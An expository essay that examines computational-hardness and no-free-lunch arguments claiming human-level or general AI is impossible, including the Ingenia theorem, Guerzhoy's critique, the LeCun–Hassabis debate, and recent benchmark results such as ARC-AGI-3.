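*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no feasible procedure can learn from examples to behave even roughly like a human, however good the examples are. It concludes that anyone trying to build human-level AI by machine learning would lack the time to do so, even with all the necessary data. The proof seems sound for the problem it formally defines, but that problem is much more general than learning from people.

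### Enough data but too little time

Kearns and Valiant used RSA encryption to show how learning can be computationally hard even when data is plentiful. In RSA, a public number N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows N can cube a number y modulo N, which means taking the remainder when y³ is divided by N. For suitable primes, every remainder has exactly one cube root, but no one knows an efficient way to find it without the primes. With N = 5 × 11 = 55, for example, 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13, so the cube root of 13 is 7. Someone who knows the primes can work out that raising 13 to the seventh power modulo 55 gives back 7.

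Now let every item be a pair (N, x) with the same N and a random x, and let the label be 1 if the cube root of x is odd. One example reveals N, and N determines the label of every x, so a learner with unlimited time needs only one example. More examples don't help an efficient learner, because it could make them itself by choosing a y and cubing it. If it could predict the labels even slightly better than chance, a known method would turn its predictions into complete cube roots and break RSA encryption, so no efficient learner exists if RSA is secure.

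In the no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, the training data don't determine the labels of unseen items, so no amount of computation can recover them. The theorem also needs no unproven assumption, unlike results that rely on the security of RSA.

Such results would be more secure if they rested on a weaker assumption. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts that Valiant hoped to base the hardness of learning on NP-hardness, but that the connection has been hard to establish. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao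 found that certain standard kinds of proof would imply the collapse of a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP, which few experts believe happens.

Researchers had more success proving hardness when they restricted what the learner may return. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved NP-hardness for a case between requiring a rule from the class and allowing any efficient rule. Van Rooij and colleagues build on this result.

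### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many pairs (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D. Here s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is something a person might do in it, written as m bits. For each situation s, a subset Bₛ of the possible behaviours B is appropriate, meaning human-like. Every situation has the same number of appropriate behaviours.

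Dr. Ingenia is given a number K and has to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. If two of eight possible behaviours are appropriate, it is 25%, and A has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

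The other conditions also make Dr. Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no noise or sampling bias, a good enough program exists, and she may use any present or future learning method. The candidate programs may all run quickly, so a hardness result can't be due to the time it takes to run A. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real engineering problem is at least as hard as hers.

### The reduction

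The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a way to sample pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. Exactly one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x, or
- no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin flip.

The problem is to decide which. "Noticeably" refers to a margin that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. For n = 1,000 and a typical choice of the constant in the definition, the margin is about 3 in ten billion. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of this problem from Hirahara and argue by contradiction.

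1. Suppose an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K = k, and run M on the samples.
2. If a perfect program exists, M returns a program that beats a coin flip by at least ε(n), with probability at least δ(n).
3. Run M many times and test each program it returns on fresh samples. If n = 1,000 and both δ(n) and ε(n) are 1/1,000, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With 22 million fresh samples per program, the tests are reliable enough to tell 50.1% from 50%.
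4. If no short program beats chance, everything M returns does no better than a coin flip, apart from the tiny margin, and fails the test.
5. The tests therefore decide Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Since no efficient method can do that (unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms), M doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem and write that scaling up to realistic situations would take astronomical amounts of time and numbers of samples. The proof supports this only for time. If a perfect program exists, the bound for finite classes in the first section shows that about 14 examples per bit of program length are enough to bring the error down to 5%. For a billion-bit program, that is about 14 billion examples. The difficulty is finding a good program among about 2^1,000,000,000 candidates.

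### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and call such systems "decoys". They argue that however much these systems improve, they will still be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that if a system seems human-like, its users haven't tested it rigorously enough. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because these too apply to an unlimited range of situations. In their view, building the abilities separately would not help, because an efficient way of making and combining them would solve the whole problem efficiently.

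They mainly argue against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that we can know a search will succeed in practice only if we have a feasible procedure for carrying it out, and that the theorem shows there is none.

In 2024, Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch studies, published a report on a talk by van Rooij. The report describes learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is more cautious than the published abstract, which does not include that qualification.

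### Two meanings of D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of D. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. A method that worked on human behaviour might return nonsense when run on data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Step 2 would then fail, and there would be no contradiction.

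The theorem's wording supports this. The formal problem takes as input a number K and a way of sampling from "a distribution", with no condition that ties the distribution to people. Guerzhoy quotes the appendix as requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". Van Rooij and colleagues write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". This wouldn't matter if the reduction turned each instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into an instance of learning from people, but step 1 only renames the strings.

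To show that the argument must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. His second example avoids the objection that these networks still make mistakes. By the same argument, it would be intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

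Hardness over all distributions is a worst-case result. Guerzhoy compares it to the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The general problem is NP-complete, but formulas whose clauses each contain two variables are easy. Showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most conceivable distributions of moves.

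Restricting the distributions can make learning much easier. Hirahara and Nanashima identify two worst-case demands of PAC learning in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, one of which concerns distributions. Blanc, Koch and colleagues relaxed that demand by allowing only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. They found a class that needs exponentially many examples in the standard setting but can be learned in polynomial time in theirs. This restriction doesn't help Dr. Ingenia, because the Ingenia theorem already assumes it. But the result shows that a proof of intractability for a broad family of distributions need not hold for a narrower one.

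### A standard that is too low

The theorem's generous success condition causes a further problem when we apply it to people. A program can ignore the situation and always do the same thing. The average success rate of such programs, taken over all possible behaviours, is exactly |Bₛ|/|B|, the chance level. Some fixed behaviour therefore beats chance unless every behaviour is appropriate equally often.

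Suppose the behaviours are text replies of 12 characters, at eight bits each. There are about 8 × 10^28 such strings, so even if a million of them suit any given message, a random string is almost never appropriate. If a program that always answers "I don't know" is appropriate for just one message in a hundred, it beats chance by nearly a percentage point, and a learner could find such a reply by picking a common one from the data. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, but a one-line program probably meets it for ordinary conversation.

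This shows that the theorem's difficulty comes from distributions in which no simple regularity helps at all, and human behaviour is not one of them. The program is still not human-like in any useful sense.

The limit on program length also matters, because the reduction needs K = k. A program longer than k bits might beat chance even when no shorter one does, and the test in step 4 would then give the wrong answer. So the theorem does not cover an engineer who has far more memory than a good program needs. A cryptographic assumption would extend the result to this case, because under it the RSA labels are hard to predict with any efficient program of any length, but it would not make D any more like human behaviour.

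### What a repaired proof would need

According to Guerzhoy, a valid proof would need mathematical definitions of D and of what counts as human-like. Defining D is harder than it may seem, because NP-hardness concerns how the work grows over an infinite family of inputs. If D were one fixed distribution over situations of one fixed length, the problem would have a single correct input, and a program that printed a suitable A would solve it at once. Perhaps nobody knows how to write that program, but complexity theory can't rule it out. A repaired proof would therefore have to define human behaviour in ever longer situations.

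A proof for a specific distribution D would also have to cover learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour. Convolutional networks have such a bias for photographs, and an equally suitable one for human behaviour may or may not exist. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the existing proof contains no error about bias, since it covers every method at once.

Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including ones whose results no efficient learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If people write down intermediate steps and the data include them, learning may become much easier, as it does with the chain-of-thought data described earlier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a cipher, learning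 is impossible for the uninteresting reason that information is missing. Even a provably hard part would not be enough for the theorem as it stands, because a learner that matches people in 1% of situations and does no worse than chance in the rest beats chance overall.

### The case for the theorem

The best defence is that the theorem refutes a tempting inference. If human behaviour results from an efficient computation, it doesn't follow that an efficient learner could recover that computation from enough examples, even with perfect data and a low standard of success. Anyone who expects machine learning to succeed must rely on some further property of human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues can fairly ask what that property is and why current methods exploit it. They can also point out that people think about an open-ended range of subjects, so a regularity that makes chess or photographs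 learnable may be of little use elsewhere.

This defence supports the cautious wording from the talk, but not the claim that human-level AI is intractable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that such AI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a method will fail. Engineers often succeed with methods that have no guarantee, as in much of deep learning.

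Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. A workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), restates the critique and classifies the theorem among claims that human-level language can't be learned from a feasible amount of data. That label doesn't fit well, because the proof limits the learner's computing time, and a sample of moderate size contains enough information.

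The workshop paper also questions the assumption that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Physical processes on Earth have produced organisms with human-level language. Guerzhoy argues that if producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely has happened. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

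This argument is weaker than his objection to the proof. Evolution solved at most one case of the problem, and an intractable problem can have easy cases, as his own comparison with logical formulas shows. Evolution also had no examples of human behaviour to learn from.

Children are a closer comparison. They come to behave like the people around them within a few years, from data much worse than Dr. Ingenia's, so the task is feasible for at least one kind of learner with the right inductive bias. Engineers may still fail to find such a bias. Children also learn by asking questions and trying things out, not only from a fixed stream of examples.

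## The claim that no free lunch rules out general intelligence

Van Rooij and colleagues based their impossibility claim on computing time. A more common argument is that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be general because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner succeeds on every problem. The theorems are correct, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "general" means.

### LeCun and Hassabis

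In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasons. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general. As an example, he said that people play chess badly compared with computers because they cannot keep enough positions in memory to search far ahead.

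Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

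LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, according to a report on the trading platform Webull. He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could run any program with unlimited memory. But he said that in practice it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

Every physical machine can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. A system with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, so it can represent at most 2^b functions. To be able to represent every possible yes-or-no labelling of 60-bit strings, it would need 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes, and each further input bit would double this. The limit therefore applies to brains as well as computers. Moreover, nearly all the functions they cannot represent are patternless tables that nobody would want to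 learn.

### The case for specialization

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is often called the greatest chess player in history but is good only by human standards.

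Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis by distinguishing universal intelligence, which would act well in all computable environments, from general intelligence in his sense, which would adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They hold that people have neither, because human memory, time and attention are finite. But Hassabis made his theoretical claim on the condition that there is *enough* time and memory, so it can be true even if, as they say, people fall far short of that condition.

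They then examine existing definitions of AGI, including proposals by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, Meredith Morris and colleagues, OpenAI, and François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC reasoning tests. They say a useful definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and let people measure progress.

| Source of definition | AGI or intelligence means | Objection by Goldfeder and colleagues |
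|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | inconsistent, because human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis | doing nearly any cognitive task that people can do | inconsistent, because it leaves out physical tasks |
| OpenAI | outperforming people at most economically valuable work | inconsistent, because it covers only some tasks, and hard to assess |
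| Chollet | acquiring new skills efficiently | inconsistent, because he calls people general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues | performing a wide range of tasks at human level or above | not feasible with finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter | achieving goals in a wide range of environments | not feasible with finite resources |

Their alternative is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

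To show that true generality is infeasible, they cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. It has the same averaging form as Wolpert's theorem about learning. They also argue from finite energy. Others who cite "no free lunch" may mean the worst-case theorem, so there are three arguments to test, each with its own premises.

### Average over all problems

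1. A general intelligence would do better than chance on average over all problems, counted equally.
2. On that average, no learner does better than chance on cases it has not seen.
3. Therefore nothing is a general intelligence.

Premise 2 is Wolpert's result, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates it with a small example. An unknown function assigns one of the numbers 0 to 18 to each of the numbers 0 to 18. A learner sees that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give any particular value at 0. The rule "output equals input" predicts 0. Another rule that fits all three observations is

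x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the output is the remainder after division by 19. This rule predicts 9. The data do not favour either rule, although nearly everyone would choose the simpler one.

Premise 1 is much less plausible. On an equally weighted average over unseen cases, a person, a cat and a coin get the same score, so this average does not measure what anyone means by generality. It also gives specialists and generalists the same score, so it cannot support the claim that specialists do better. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that improving performance requires assumptions about the target problems. Once we weight problems by how often they occur or how much they matter, learners can get different scores.

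A defender of the argument can ask what justifies any other weighting. The obvious justification is past experience, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends the counting argument to cover it. If all possible sequences of problems are equally likely, then even after someone has completely solved a thousand problems, the next one is still equally likely to be any function.

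In a hypothetical example of evolution, each creature in an enormous population computes some function from the 19 numbers to themselves. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose output equals that number survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, selection has produced no general skill, and only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number.

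Every successful learner must therefore have started with some bias that it did not learn. This important result does not make equal weighting the right standard, because equal weighting is itself an assumption about the world, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald pointed out. Real evolution did not start from a uniform population, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

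The same paper suggests a better standard, based on the work of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A learner should never do much worse than any method people could use. A program that happened to contain next year's sports results would beat the learner, but it doesn't count because nobody has access to it. The paper's learner that meets this standard is a version of Solomonoff's and therefore uncomputable. Still, the standard shows that a learner can have very broad competence without beating chance on the equally weighted average.

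### Every problem by a deadline

1. A general intelligence would be accurate on every problem after a number of examples fixed in advance.
2. For every learner and every such number, there is a problem on which that learner fails and another succeeds.
3. Therefore nothing is a general intelligence.

Premise 2 follows from the worst-case theorem if there are enough possible items. Premise 1 requires success on every problem, including those with no pattern. A woman who has taught herself plumbing, Portuguese and organic chemistry would not meet this requirement, because she could not predict the labels in a table with no pattern.

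None of the definitions in the table requires this much. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with an educated adult, and OpenAI requires success at "most" valuable work. The Legg–Hutter score gives complex environments little weight, so an agent can score well while failing in countless complex ones. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the score because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments, but it has no pass mark and can still be used to rank finite systems.

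The statement that no method is *best* on every problem also does not rule out a general method. Suppose each of 100 specialized programs scores 95% on its own task, and another program scores 93% on each of the 100 tasks. Most people would call only the last program general, even though it is not the best at any task.

### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

1. A learner has a finite amount of energy.
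2. A general learner has to learn infinitely many tasks.
3. Each task uses its own share of the energy.
4. As the number of tasks grows, the average share approaches zero.
5. No learner can learn a task with almost no energy.
6. Therefore no learner is general.

This argument differs from the no-free-lunch theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues present it as a restatement. The theorem applies even to a learner with unlimited energy, whereas in this argument the learner fails because its energy is limited.

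Premise 4 is arithmetic, since a thousand units of energy spread over a million tasks leave 0.001 units for each. Premise 2 wrongly equates being able to learn any task with learning every task. Someone who could learn any of the world's roughly 7,000 languages needs energy only for the ones she chooses to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same distinction when they define their goal as the ability to adapt to new tasks rather than mastery of every task at once.

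Premise 3 is false when tasks share structure. A pupil who learns the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can add any of the trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits, which is much easier than memorizing every answer. The same knowledge covers numbers of any length, so a fixed amount of learning is enough for an infinite set of tasks, although longer sums still take longer to work out.

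Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have a common structure. They also describe *negative transfer*, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity or pull its weights in different directions, and performance falls. How often each effect occurs must be measured and cannot be inferred from the division of energy. In the compression tests described earlier, for example, a large language model trained only on text produced smaller image files than PNG did, not counting the size of the model.

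Their main evidence for specialization is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect that a single AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it had specialized parts and sent each request to the right one. This exception undermines most of the argument, because a system with a protein module and a laundry module can match the specialists at both tasks, and its users don't need to know that it has modules. Energy limits how many modules one can train, but the remaining disagreement is about how to build a general system and how broad it can be.

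Given the same data and budget, a specialist can always at least match a generalist on a single task, because it could use the same method and ignore other tasks. But the generalist may still be excellent at that task.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, so broad competence across arbitrary environments probably requires a lot of computation. This worst-case result, like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, does not show that the plans people or machines actually need are hard to find.

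### Running every program and learning every pattern

Hassabis's claim also has a gap, because a machine that can run any program may be unable to find the right one. An ordinary laptop is Turing complete apart from its limited memory, but it learns nothing until someone installs a learning program. The memorizing spam filter only stores messages and looks them up, yet it eventually learns any fixed labelling of messages. Turing completeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for learning a very wide range of things.

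Taken literally, the claim is false for sequence prediction. Putnam's argument shows that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never does noticeably better than chance, even with unlimited time, memory and data. If brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis says, the argument applies to them too.

A weaker version of the claim is true, because Legg's simple but impractically slow predictor learns every sequence that some program prints fast enough. Even this version is not enough for agents, because they may get the data they need only after making an irreversible mistake.

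"Learn" can also include being taught. A universal machine can carry out any procedure someone writes down for it, and so can a person with pen and paper, though slowly. This is a useful kind of generality, but it does not include the ability to discover a procedure from examples.

### Does the argument also rule out human intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to any rule that turns data into predictions, including one that runs in a brain. If they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in people. The theorems therefore don't support the argument that people have general intelligence but machines cannot have it.

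The objection that people also fail this standard for generality does not refute LeCun and his co-authors, who accept that people are specialized. But accepting this makes their conclusion much less important for the future of AI. If people fail the standard, a machine could fail it too and still do everything people do. The system they propose would be able to surpass people at every human task, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

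Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing only about a word. They answer that a field needs a clear goal, and that treating people as the model of generality may lead researchers to imitate human abilities instead of working on useful tasks that people cannot do. That is a reasonable argument about research priorities, but it does not show that anything is impossible.

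Chollet's view is easier to defend. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as saying that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and call this a contradiction in terms. But people often use "general" in a limited sense. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of complaints but does not perform heart surgery. If generality is a matter of degree, a system can become more general without coming close to solving every problem.

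### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this relativity part of the definition of AGI. An agent counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure, and a budget for resources such as computation, memory, data and time. The definition has nine conditions, including breadth, which requires the agent to reach performance level θ with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from the distribution. Others include rapid adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks, the ability to combine skills, and accurate confidence in its own success.

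This definition requires claims specific enough to test, such as "given an hour of computation, the system succeeds on 95% of the tasks in this office," rather than "the system is general." Majumdar proves that an agent can satisfy the definition under one distribution and fail it under another. To show this, it is enough to compare a distribution containing only a task the agent can do with one containing only a task it cannot do.

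Two of his other conclusions go further than their proofs. He claims that if the agent fails any task, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make it lose its breadth. But the proof mixes a failed task into the distribution, and that task's share has to be larger than δ. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on 99%. If we replace 2% of the tasks with ones it cannot do, it still succeeds on about 97%. No change that affects less than four percentage points of the probability can bring it below 95%.

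He also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score under any distribution over the tasks equals its score on its worst task. From this he concludes that AGI cannot be defined by a score that the agent must exceed under every distribution. But it can be, because the equation implies that an agent meets this standard if it exceeds the score on each task in the list. No agent can do so if the list contains enough unrelated problems, but proving this requires a separate argument.

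Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it is AGI, and that an agent therefore cannot rely on such a procedure to certify itself. Even if this is right, it does not prevent people from showing that a particular agent meets a particular standard. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs stop.

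### An impossibility argument without no free lunch

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also conclude that AGI is impossible, but for a different reason. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can model only partially. In their view, computers can only run mathematical models, so they cannot reproduce the full range of human intelligence.

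The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns processes that are not ergodic, in which even a very long run may be unrepresentative. In an example they take from the physicist Ole Peters, a fair coin decides in each round whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average wealth over many players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is 131 times the stake, while the median player has about half of 1% of the stake left. They infer that success on past data from such a process guarantees nothing about the future, because the future may follow a different distribution.

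The gamble is easy to learn, however. Anyone who watches a single player for long enough can see that each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 about equally often, and no better forecast of the next round is possible. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack such regularity. Their conclusion therefore depends on this further claim about real systems, which does not follow from the definition of ergodicity. Solomonoff's error bound, for instance, requires a computable source but not an ergodic one. A method may also work on new data without a guarantee that it will.

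The comparison with people is a bigger problem for them than for LeCun. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They are also materialists, so by their own account the brain is a physical system that does what they say no machine can do.

They answer that nobody can obtain the necessary model. Simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and even a perfect simulation would reproduce only a single course of events. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. But an engineer does not need a complete model of a brain to train a learner, and brains themselves evolved without anyone having one.

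### What benchmark scores can show

Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. OpenAI's researchers had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the training data included them. When SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap exists because the newer test's problems are harder.

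These faults inflate the score of a model that has seen the answers and lower the score of one whose correct solution fails a faulty test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed benchmark does not prove that an ability is missing.

Majumdar gives a bound on how misleading familiar tasks can be. If an agent has trained on n tasks, its expected score on them differs from its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution by at most

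√(2I/n)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and I measures how much information the trained agent contains about those tasks. For I = 50 and 10,000 tasks, the difference is at most ten percentage points. With only 100 tasks, the bound rises to 100 points and guarantees nothing. Majumdar takes a small I as a reason to doubt apparent progress, but in the formula a small I makes the score *more* reliable.

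Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on held-out, constantly renewed tests that are hard to optimize for. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this prediction. Its environments are like small video games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, bases its verified scores on a "semi-private" set that it does not publish.

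The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.37% for a leading AI model when the test came out in March 2026. An April revision gives 0.50%, for a different model. On September 3, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. The difference between the two September scores comes from the harness, not from progress over time. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

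The no-free-lunch theorems did not change between March and September, so they cannot be what kept the early scores near zero. The improvement is strong evidence against the view that the theorems prevent machines from learning unfamiliar tasks of this kind. It also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, but not decisively, because developers had about six months to prepare for this type of task.

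No score of this kind could show that a system succeeds on every problem. In Majumdar's terms, it measures performance with one set of resources on one distribution, made up of environments that people designed and can solve. It provides little evidence about tasks that people cannot do, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider important. Testing their claim that specialists do better would require comparing a general system with specialized ones on the same tasks, with equal data and energy.
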